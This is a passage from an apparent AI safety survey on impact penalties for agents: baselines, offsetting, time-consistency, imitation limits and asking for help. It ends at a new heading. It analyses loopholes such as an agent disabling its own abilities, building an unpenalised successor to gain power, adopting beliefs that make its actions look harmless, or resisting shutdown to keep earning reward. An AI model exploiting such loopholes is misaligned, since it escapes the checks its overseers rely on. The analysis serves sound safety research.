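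On its own, however, this baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that point, so the agent receives no penalty.

Inaction rollouts, which helped AUP to detect a coming shutdown, are meant to fix this too. They compare acting and then idling with idling in place of that action as well. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps by giving each state a rollout value

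$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ idle steps and $V_x$ is how easily the agent could reach state $x$ from there. For AUP, $V_x$ is how well it could pursue auxiliary goal $x$.

Suppose $x$ is the state with an intact vase, which the agent can reach immediately until the vase breaks. With the vase safe on a shelf, the rollout value is 1. If the vase is on a belt and will break in two steps, the value is $1-\gamma^2$, or about 0.02 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so putting it there counts as a loss of 0.98. If the vase will break in 100 steps instead, the loss is only 0.37, so the agent is penalized less for destroying something slowly.

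Lindner and colleagues object that a rollout can also exaggerate harm, because it assumes the agent never acts again. In the rollout, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so every jump looks like a fall. They suggest instead predicting what the agent would do next.

### The open door and the red light

Even accurate rollouts are not always enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, but if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door.

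With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. The penalty applies whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door brings no reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.05 for the extra step of closing the door, and each applies once. The agent's total penalty is then 0.5 if it leaves the door open and 0.55 if it closes it, so it does better by leaving the door open.

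| Baseline and measure | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| Inaction from the start | −0.5 | −0.05 |

If gains are penalized too, the agent has even less reason to close the door, because saving the vase is another change from the default. With the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door, because it compares the result with what would have happened if it had never left the house.

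The problem is more serious when the agent drives a car. The agent accelerates to reach its destination, and the car then keeps rolling at the same speed unless somebody brakes. The light ahead is red, and a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout predicts a collision when the agent accelerates, so the agent is penalized at that point. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake. A larger penalty could stop the agent from setting off at all, but could not make it brake later. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light.

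Closing the door and braking are also forms of offsetting, since the agent undoes effects it set in motion. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind that prevents accidents, while the inaction baseline allows all of it, including putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The cases differ because saving the vase was the purpose of one task, whereas opening the door was only a means to another, and neither baseline contains that information.

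Using the agent's real plans in the rollout, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would only partly help. The agent would incur no penalty for opening the door if it planned to close it. But once outside, it would save time by leaving the door open, so this works only if the agent sticks to its original plan.

### Rewarding a task that stays done

Krakovna and colleagues recommend using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. The designer rewards the agent at every step that the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. If this reward is 1 per step and the penalty for saving the vase is less than 1 per step, the agent has no incentive to put the vase back. The designer has to specify which results belong to the task, but not everything the agent should avoid.

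Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that the completed task may itself have harmful effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for those effects. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 2 per step for keeping a flooded cellar dry. In some houses, the pump also drains a neighbour's well, which adds 1 per step to the penalty. A reward of 2.5 per step would make the robot pump only where the well is safe. But a designer who doesn't know these numbers might choose 5 to make sure the cellar stays dry, and the robot would then pump even where this drains the well.

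They also point out that many tasks have no final state to reward. A delivery robot, for example, earns a reward for each parcel and never finishes its deliveries. Finally, an agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being shut down, whereas an agent rewarded only once would have nothing more to gain from staying on.

Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Once it has rescued the vase, the comparison begins with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. In the shopping example, the agent earns its reward only at the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door on the way. But if the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline also restarts at every step, which makes it the same as the stepwise baseline.

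Naiff and Goel consider a similar compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. The agent could then close a door it has just opened without trying to reverse something it did long ago. They think that short-term offsetting is often useful and seldom very harmful, whereas reversing an old change can hurt people who have come to rely on it. But the agent would ignore any harm that appears after the plan ends.

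Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting directly. Given a diagram of what causes what, a program could find all the effects of reaching the goal and stop the agent from undoing those effects, while letting it undo others. The agent would be allowed to prevent the wind from breaking the vase, because that follows from the open door, not from being at the shop. However, somebody has to supply the diagram, and Lindner and colleagues had not worked out how to apply the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

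### What each baseline assumes about people

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to match what people want. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already matches what people want when the agent is switched on. This is plausible for a tidy room, but not for a restaurant where customers are waiting to eat.

The inaction baseline assumes that people and natural processes would arrange things well without the agent. An agent using it therefore lets the diner eat the sushi. But the baseline also treats the vase falling off the belt as how things should go, even though somebody has asked the agent to prevent it.

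The stepwise inaction baseline relies on people continuing to adjust to what the agent does. If a robot moves a desk to the wrong place, somebody can move it back, and the robot shouldn't resist. But people can't adjust to changes that they can't reverse or don't notice in time, such as when a car is already going through a red light as a pedestrian crosses.

### Inferring preferences from the starting state

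The starting state can also be evidence of what people want, rather than a state to preserve. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle. If Alice didn't mind breaking the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she chose at random, the vase had a $1/2^{10}$ chance of surviving, or about 0.1 per cent, but if she was careful, it was almost certain to survive. The room gives no similar evidence about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because it would look the same either way.

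The method describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight. If $\theta$ stands for these weights and $s_0$ is the state that the robot finds, the program looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where the sum covers every history $\tau$ of Alice's actions that ends in $s_0$. The model assumes that Alice usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when the options are nearly equal. The robot then maximises a combination of the inferred reward and its task reward.

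Shah and colleagues compared this with a penalty for any change from the starting features and with relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apple harvest | fails | fails | fails | passes |
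| Batteries, easy | passes | only at a low weight | only at a low weight | passes |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

In the second test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately to keep it in the same place. This is worse than taking the sushi, because the robot destroyed something valuable.

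Inferring preferences from the starting state did not lead to interference here, although Krakovna and colleagues expected that it also would when the surroundings change. The program gave a negative weight to a broken train but no weight to the train's position, since a preference for one position did not help to explain what the robot found. One small test doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a method can use the starting state without making the robot keep everything as it was.

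The method can also recognise good changes. In the battery tests, the train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, and in the hard version the task reward doesn't mention the train. The robot found one of two batteries gone and the train still running. It inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train going, and also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. It then put the last battery in the train, whereas both penalties discouraged this as a side effect.

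In the apple test, the robot had no task reward. It saw two apples in a basket and concluded that it should pick more. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The results also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it may conclude that she doesn't want apples, because she could have picked many more in that time.

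These experiments required a complete model of how the world works and a list of features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-written features with learned ones and trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the state the robot finds. In tests on simulated robots, the method recovered fairly good behaviour from a few states. The paper nonetheless concludes that such evidence can't completely replace a designer's reward.

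The method's main weakness for protecting existing value is that it learns only from things people could have changed. In the last test, Alice's route never went near the vase, so the robot couldn't infer from the vase's survival whether she wanted it intact, and broke it. When the robot didn't assume it knew where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. But this change won't help with things that no human action has preserved. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but it is there in spite of what they have done, so the robot would not infer that they want to keep it.

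## Which baselines hold up for an agent that never finishes?

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents 20 steps to deal with the vase on the conveyor belt, and then the program reset the board. An open-ended agent might run a warehouse for twenty years, while the town around it changes and engineers replace most of its software. A baseline suits such an agent only if it passes four tests:

- People can still say what the baseline is, and estimate it, after years of operation.
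- Small losses count when they add up to a large one.
- The agent is time-consistent, meaning that it would never pay to restrict what its later self can choose.
- The comparison still makes sense after the agent has gained new abilities or changed its model of the world.

### Comparing with a distant past

The starting state is easy to know if somebody records it, but the record goes out of date. Suppose a house has 1,000 features, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of changing for good, whatever the agent does. After a year, only about 26 features still match the record. The penalty then mainly reflects how long the agent has been running.

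The record also leaves out everything created since the agent began. If a child made a drawing last week, burning it brings the house closer to its starting state. The starting-state baseline protects what existed at the start, which makes up less and less of what exists as the years pass.

The inaction baseline accounts for changes the agent didn't cause, but using it requires working out what the world would be like if the agent had never acted. That is feasible for 20 steps on a small board. It is much harder after a robot has made deliveries in a town for ten years, because shops have opened and closed as a result, and nobody can observe what the town would have been like without the robot.

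*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* avoids tracking this other world by using a single forecast from before deployment. Its baseline value is

$$V^{\varnothing} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s^{\varnothing}_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s^{\varnothing}_t$ is the state at time $t$ if nobody deploys the agent. The average covers the designer's uncertainty about how the world works and about which reward function $r$ expresses what they want. With $\gamma$ below 1, the total is finite even though the agent never stops.

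The paper adds a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as an arbitrary arrangement of the world. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and this lower value is 20. An agent that reduces the value to 95 has done some harm, while one that reduces it to 30 has destroyed seven-eighths of the difference between the baseline and the lower value. This comparison could help a designer decide whether to deploy an agent. But a running agent can't use one number for the whole future to work out which of its changes to avoid.

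Naiff and Goel warn that even if the agent knew what the world would be like without it, moving towards that world could harm people who rely on its earlier changes. Suppose a robot has pumped water to dry land for ten years and a village has grown up there. Without the robot there would be no village, so the village counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the robot can lower its penalty by turning off the pump. The village has existing value in the ordinary sense, but neither the starting-state baseline nor the inaction baseline includes it.

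### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise inaction baseline is easier to estimate, because the two worlds it compares were the same one step ago. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) describes a way to learn the difference between them directly. The method changes only the agent's first action and assumes the same fixed policy afterwards. It subtracts the expected future events under a reference action from those under the chosen action. The result is positive for events the chosen action makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Events that are equally likely either way cancel out, so the agent can ignore most of the world. A designer can later apply any bounded reward function to the result.

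This makes the baseline knowable but not safe. Naiff and Goel, following Krakovna and colleagues, give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve. If the car does nothing, it crashes. A measure that counts gains as well as losses would penalize the car heavily for steering safely, because staying on the road is so different from crashing. A measure that counts only losses would permit almost anything, because even scraping along a barrier leaves the car better off than crashing.

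Lindner and colleagues observe that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. The more continuous work people hand over, the more often this will happen. A system that has controlled a hospital's ventilation for years can't safely stop either. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to replace the no-op, but say that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They think somebody has to solve this problem before impact penalties can work for such tasks.

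*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) offers a partial solution from insurance. Each action with outside effects incurs a charge for the risk it adds relative to a safe default for that kind of action. For example, the agent could save a draft instead of sending an email, or log a proposal to delete a database table instead of deleting it. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, because otherwise an operator could pick whichever default minimized the charge.

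Such defaults suit office software, where little usually happens while a draft is unsent. They work less well if the email warns of a fire. The car's default might be to pull over, but this requires steering and braking through the curve, so the designer has to supply a whole driving policy.

### Losses that add up

The stepwise baseline also resets at every step, so it never compares the present with how things were a year ago. If an agent's work removes 0.5 per cent of the remaining options each day, each daily loss looks small, but after 365 days only $0.995^{365}$, or about 16 per cent, of the options are left.

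The daily penalties add up to the full loss of 84 per cent, but each day the agent compares only that day's loss with that day's reward. The daily loss shrinks because there is less left to lose. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty falls from 0.005 on the first day to 0.0008 on the last, so a job worth 0.006 a day seems worthwhile throughout. The agent receives the smallest penalties for destroying the last few options, which people would probably miss most.

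A daily limit of 1 per cent doesn't help, since this agent would never reach it. A total limit of 20 per cent would stop the agent after 44 days.

Chen's charge depends on a running total. If $E$ measures the agent's exposure to losses so far and $\Delta E$ is what the next action adds, the charge is

$$\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$$

where $\Phi$ is a function that never decreases. When we add up the charges for a series of actions, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving only the difference between $\Phi$ at the end and $\Phi$ at the start. An agent therefore saves nothing by splitting a large action into small ones.

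For example, if $\Phi(E) = E^2$, ten successive actions of one unit each incur charges of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. The charge for each further unit rises as losses accumulate, but the total is 100, the same as for one action of ten units.

This works only if the running total includes every action that should be counted together. In Chen's scheme, the total might cover one company, one type of action and one period of time. If it were reset to zero after every unit, ten units would cost 10 instead of 100. Chen warns that the proof doesn't rule out an operator spreading actions over several sessions, companies or proxy agents, so the contract has to group these under one total.

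Chen also gives the agent a fixed budget. Before each action, a program estimates an upper bound on the action's charge. The agent acts only if this bound fits within the remaining budget, and the program then subtracts the bound from the budget. If the probability that all the bounds are correct is at least $1-\delta$, the total charge stays within the budget with at least that probability.

Chen's model has a final step, and its budget becomes a problem if the agent never finishes. With a budget of 10 and a bound of 0.1 per action, an agent can act 100 times before it has to use the safe defaults or ask for approval. If people top up the budget every year, the agent can continue, but nothing limits its total damage. To work forever on a fixed budget, it would need tasks whose bounds are zero or shrink fast enough that their total stays within the budget.

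### Paying to restrict oneself

Some impact penalties give an agent a reason to limit its own future choices. For example, suppose an agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) has to walk 16 steps from the west end of a corridor to the east end. Its one auxiliary goal is to press a red button two steps south of the corridor's midpoint. The button is worth $0.9^n$ from $n$ steps away, which is 0.35 at either end of the corridor and 0.81 in the middle. With $\lambda = 1$, the stepwise inaction baseline and no discounting of penalties, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.46 for walking to the middle and another 0.46 for walking on to the end.

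If the agent can permanently disable its ability to move south before it sets off, doing so lowers the button's value from 0.35 to 0 and incurs a penalty of 0.35. The value then stays at 0 for the whole walk, so there are no more penalties. Disabling itself saves the agent 0.57, and it would give up almost that much reward for the chance to do so, which means a penalty meant to preserve options has given it a reason to destroy one.

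Stuart Armstrong had already argued that impact penalties are time-inconsistent. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he concluded that the problem comes from measures that depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions. AUP and relative reachability both work this way, so removing an action can change the penalty under any of the three standard baselines. If a penalty depends only on the state of the world, such as the number of intact vases, it is simply a reward function, and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. This holds even with the stepwise baseline, which had seemed a possible cause because it restarts at every step.

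Armstrong adds that such an agent is only "kinda" time-consistent. We can describe a disabled robot either as having fewer actions or as being in a state where trying to move south has no effect. Under the second description, the agent never restricts its later self's list of actions, but it may still put its later self in a state where some of those actions don't work.

A commenter doubted that an agent could restrict itself without penalty, because a complete model of the world should include a robot breaking its own legs and the effects of doing so. This is a fair objection to examples in which the restriction carries no penalty, but in the corridor the agent gains overall even after incurring the full penalty for disabling itself.

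The commenter also suggested that a program outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. Disabling the southward movement would then not lower the penalty. If the program did account for such restrictions, the agent might avoid the penalty just by promising to always follow the plan with the lowest penalty. A program that treated the promise as binding would leave all other plans out of its calculation.

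However, an outside program that always assumes the agent's original abilities will be wrong after an upgrade. If engineers give a robot a new arm, the program can't detect the loss of anything the robot could do only with that arm.

Measures that don't depend on the agent's best possible plan are safer. Chen's charge and *Counterfactual Quotient Models* both assume a fixed policy after the action in question, and Overman and Bayati use scores from other models. Chen also proves a related form of time-consistency for the risk measure, which means that if one plan is certain to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it must look at least as risky today.

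### Restarts, windows and final distances

Restarting the inaction baseline at each reward keeps the comparison recent, but it also ends the penalty for earlier damage. If a delivery robot crushes a flower bed, the penalty applies only until the robot delivers its parcel, when the crushed flower bed becomes part of the new baseline.

The robot can exploit this by looking for a quick reward after causing damage. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per step. If the next delivery is 100 steps away, the total penalty is 50, but if the robot can first drop off a letter two steps away, the total is only 1.

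Naiff and Goel's compromise compares the agent's plan with inaction over a fixed number of steps, so it also leaves out earlier losses. If an agent removes 0.5 per cent of the options a day, a 30-day window never shows a loss of more than 14 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent per window would slow the agent down, but after ten years it could still have destroyed 99.8 per cent of the options. A longer window would include more of the past losses, but the agent would have to predict what would happen without its actions over a longer period.

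Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, studied a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact. If $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at step $t$, the penalty for the next step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$. When we discount these penalties and add them up, nearly everything cancels. If the agent starts at the baseline and stops after $T$ steps, the total is

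$$\gamma^T d_T$$

This method suits tasks that end, because the agent can make a temporary mess as long as it cleans up by then. In gridworld tests, the method prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks.

For an agent that never stops, the total penalty shrinks toward zero. Suppose the agent breaks a vase on its first step, which raises the distance from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for that step is 0.99. At every later step, the penalty is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which offsets a little of the first one. After 1,000 steps, the discounted total is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

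People could divide the agent's work into jobs of 100 steps, so that the penalty for breaking a vase would be 0.37. But the agent must not be able to postpone the end of a job, since every delay reduces the penalty.

### Comparing with a trusted policy

Designers can also compare the agent with a policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful people. This baseline solves the winding road, because a careful driver steers. But it also permits whatever damage the trusted people do, and an agent that works a hundred times as fast as a person can do a year's worth of that damage in under four days.

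One such method is quantilisation, which Taylor investigated in 2016. The agent ranks the actions the trusted policy might take by expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by how likely the policy was to take them. No action is then more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted policy.

With $q = 0.1$, the rule could raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million per step to up to one in 100,000. Over 100,000 steps, the total chance of disaster could then rise from about 10 per cent to about 63 per cent. Because the rule limits only the added risk of each choice, the total risk can keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

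Another method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the trusted one. Any finite limit rules out actions the trusted policy would never take, because giving such an action even a tiny probability makes the divergence infinite. But designers seldom have the trusted policy itself, so they usually limit the divergence from a model trained to imitate it. Developers commonly restrain language models this way during reinforcement learning.

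Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved for an ideal case, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that the protection can fail when the agent stays close to an imitator. Their imitator gives weight to every program that could have produced the people's behaviour, and more weight to shorter programs. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then does whatever maximises reward. Past data can't rule out the variant, because the event has never happened.

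If the variant is 20 bits longer, it has at least a millionth of the original's weight. The imitator therefore allows a small chance that the people it imitates would suddenly start to maximise reward. Even if they would never do so, the agent can maximise reward indefinitely with a total divergence of about 20 bits.

More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues proved that the descriptive complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so an agent that runs for years will keep meeting new situations that are simple to describe.

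They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Over a whole conversation, the agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either, which scored as neutral. Most of the divergence from the original model came from the first few silent turns, after which the original model was also likely to produce more silence. A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of comparisons.

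With the same total limit, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the average divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the average. That is good advice for a conversation, but if the agent never finishes, people must either renew the limit, as with Chen's budget, or accept that the agent will eventually have to copy the imitator exactly.

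### Asking when the policy is unclear

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. If the probabilities of all the actions then add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator restrains the agent at least as much as staying close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it may prevent the agent from doing much better than people do.

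The agent asks less often as it learns. An earlier theorem shows that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the total is finite. The agent could still keep asking questions forever, so somebody would have to remain available to answer them. For example, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, that total would be finite, and the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

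*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any learning algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the paper's algorithm does almost as well as the mentor, and both the shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

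*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work and suggests reading one version of the shortfall as the total irreversible damage. This comes close to what an open-ended agent needs, because it covers the whole lifetime rather than the average round. But the guarantee compares lifetimes of different planned lengths. An agent designed for a million rounds should do less extra damage in total than one designed for a thousand, though within either lifetime the damage can only grow. An agent without a planned end has no number of rounds to put into the formula. A designer could divide its life into ever longer stages, but would then have to keep the total damage across all stages small.

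### When the agent changes its mind about the world

An agent that learns for years will also change how it describes the world. Naiff and Goel compare this with a person who loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy, which once seemed momentous, as having almost no impact. An agent that switches from describing trees to describing cells and chemicals may have nothing left in its model that corresponds to "this old oak".

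The agent also uses its model to calculate the penalty, so it has an incentive to adopt beliefs that make its actions seem harmless. Naiff and Goel think this incentive could be even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because false beliefs about impact would help the agent achieve its goals in the real world. They suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, without altering the agent's model. This would keep the judgement of impact stable, but the classifier might be wrong about things that didn't exist when it was trained.

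Penalties based on what the agent can achieve can go wrong when it gains new abilities. Suppose an auxiliary goal is 100 steps away when a robot starts work, so it is worth 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Engineers then double the robot's speed, and the value rises to 0.61. If the penalty uses the recorded starting value and counts gains, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.24 at every step, even if it does nothing. It could avoid this penalty by damaging its own motors. With the stepwise baseline, both sides of the comparison include the faster motors, so the upgrade adds no penalty.

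The table applies the four tests to each baseline. "Depends" means the agent is time-consistent if the measure is based only on the state of the world, but may not be if it relies on the best the agent could do.

| Baseline | Knowable after years? | Counts accumulated loss? | Time-consistent? | Survives new abilities and world models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes, if somebody records it | only for things in the record | depends | no |
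| Inaction | no | yes | depends | no |
| Stepwise inaction | yes, but may be unsafe | no | depends | abilities yes, world models no |
| Inaction, restarted at each reward | if rewards are frequent | only since the last reward | depends | only until the next change |
| Moving window | if the window is short | only within the window | depends | only until the next change |
| Any baseline with the final-distance penalty | as for that baseline | fades to nothing | depends | as for that baseline |
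| Fixed safe defaults | where people can specify them | yes, if the running total never restarts | yes, with a fixed later policy | only if people update them |
| Imitation of trusted people | in familiar situations | only with a lifetime limit | yes, if the agent can't renew its own limit | no |
| Imitation with requests for help | while people can answer | only damage beyond what those people do | yes, if the agent can't renew its own limit | while people understand the new situation |

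## Whose options does the penalty protect?

Even with a sound baseline, an impact penalty can protect the wrong options. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. Suppose a construction robot knocks down a family's house and could rebuild it in 100 steps. With $\gamma_r = 0.999$, the reachability of a state with the house standing falls by only about 0.10. But the family can't build houses, so they have lost their home unless the robot rebuilds it.

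If the robot needed 1,000 steps to rebuild, the loss would be 0.63. Engineers who make the robot ten times as fast therefore also cut its penalty for demolition by about 85 per cent. Naiff and Goel make the same point more generally, that a very powerful agent has so many actions available that it can change the world drastically without losing its ability to achieve its goals. An agent can also shut people out without destroying anything. If it locks a public garden and keeps the key, it can still go everywhere it could go before.

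Turner and colleagues measured the agent's own abilities because they wanted it to still be able to pursue the right goal after its designers corrected it. A penalty based on that reasoning protects a machine the robot will need, but not the family while they are without their house. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will tell the robot to rebuild the house.

### Agents that build other agents

Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*, because they are defined by what one particular agent can do. Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent can get around some of them by creating a successor. Suppose AUP deters a warehouse robot from taking control of more machines. The robot writes a program with the same goal but no impact penalty and lets it run independently. The program then takes over the machines. The robot can't give the program orders, so the robot's abilities need not increase. If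 they would otherwise increase, the program can restrict the robot just enough to keep them at their old level.

*Subagents and impact measures* summarises Armstrong's results, which show that a successor lets an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. If the program smashes a vase, the robot loses the ability to reach a state with that vase intact, just as if the robot had smashed it. A penalty on lost abilities therefore still applies. A penalty on gained abilities may not, which is a serious problem for AUP because it penalises gains to discourage an agent from seeking power.

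The method works only if the agent does not control the successor when the successor starts to act, since otherwise the successor's actions count as the agent's own. Creating the successor must also not incur a large penalty. Naiff and Goel think these conditions do little to stop an agent from gaining power, and add that the agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything.

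A measure based on features of the world avoids this problem. For example, a change to any fact on Armstrong and Levinstein's list counts whether the AI or its successor causes it. Such a measure could also count the demolished house as a loss no matter how fast the robot builds, but only if the designer puts the house on the list.

### Impact as a change in what someone can get

Turner objects that features of the world are the wrong thing to measure. *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from the idea that bad impact is a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals". Turner later gave the example of scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach, which would be an enormous physical change but wouldn't matter to us. Losing your keys hardly changes the world but can matter a lot to you. On this view, impact always happens to someone, and the demolition has a large impact on the family because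 they can no longer live in their house.

This view ignores anything that doesn't affect what people can achieve. If a beetle species that nobody will ever discover dies out, nobody's ability to achieve anything changes. Someone who thinks the beetle has value of its own would have to count that loss separately.

AUP measures the agent's ability to achieve goals, whereas this idea of impact concerns our ability to achieve ours. Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* connects the two by proposing that goals at odds with ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. An agent that gains control of land, energy and machines leaves less for everyone else. If the conjecture is right, designers could prevent most catastrophes by stopping the agent from gaining power, without working out what every person wants.

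Turner allows for exceptions. An agent that best achieves its goal by doing nothing is harmless, even if nobody wanted it to have that goal, and an agent that values hurting people has a reason to do so besides gaining power. The theory behind the conjecture is also disputed. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems, including one by Turner and colleagues, that purport to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. Even if those theorems hold, they don't show that catastrophes happen only when an agent gains power.

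A version of AUP based on this idea penalises the agent for becoming better able to pursue its *own* goal. Turner's motivating example is an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to survive. The agent could build a machine that keeps its ability to survive from improving, and then gain a great deal of power without a penalty. This loophole is much like the one with Armstrong's successor, and it is harder to use if the auxiliary goal is the agent's own goal. When the warehouse robot's program ships more parcels, the robot can expect more reward, and that gain counts towards the penalty.

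As with the off switch, comparing with a single no-op can make the gain from creating the program look small. Suppose the program would earn the robot a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.996$, creating it now is worth 249 and creating it one step later is worth 248, a difference of 0.4 per cent. Predicting further ahead doesn't help if the robot could still create the program at the end of the prediction.

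This version also removes most of the protection for ordinary things. The robot incurs no penalty for smashing a vase beside its path, because doing so doesn't help it ship parcels. One critic objected that the method can't prevent side effects even in principle, and that the only evidence for it came from a small board with an off switch.

### Rewarding an agent for what others can do

The more direct approach is to measure other people's prospects. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, consider an agent that finishes its task before others use the same place. It doesn't know who they are or what they want, but it has a list of possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. When it reaches a final state $s'$, it earns an extra reward of

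$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much others count.

They also tested a version in which two simulated agents act at the same time. Each has to make a box in a workshop, but there is only one key. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the second agent loses 100 points if it never gets the key. The first agent's behaviour depends on the coefficient.

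| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a small coefficient is enough to make the first agent return it. A penalty based only on the first agent's own options would give it little reason to do so, because it could still use the key itself.

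The extra reward also encourages an agent to do favours nobody asked for. To discourage harm without encouraging such favours, Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Improving someone's prospects beyond their starting level then earns no extra reward. But the agent can still offset harm with benefits. If it breaks a vase worth 3 to its owner and does the owner a favour worth 3, $V$ returns to its starting value and the agent loses no reward.

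The formula also relies on a final state. If other people's prospects are bad, the agent can avoid the resulting loss of reward by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if, among other conditions, future rewards are not discounted and every step reduces its reward. An agent whose task has no end would need something like the version for agents that act at the same time, which gives the first agent a share of the others' reward at every step.

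### Measuring people's power

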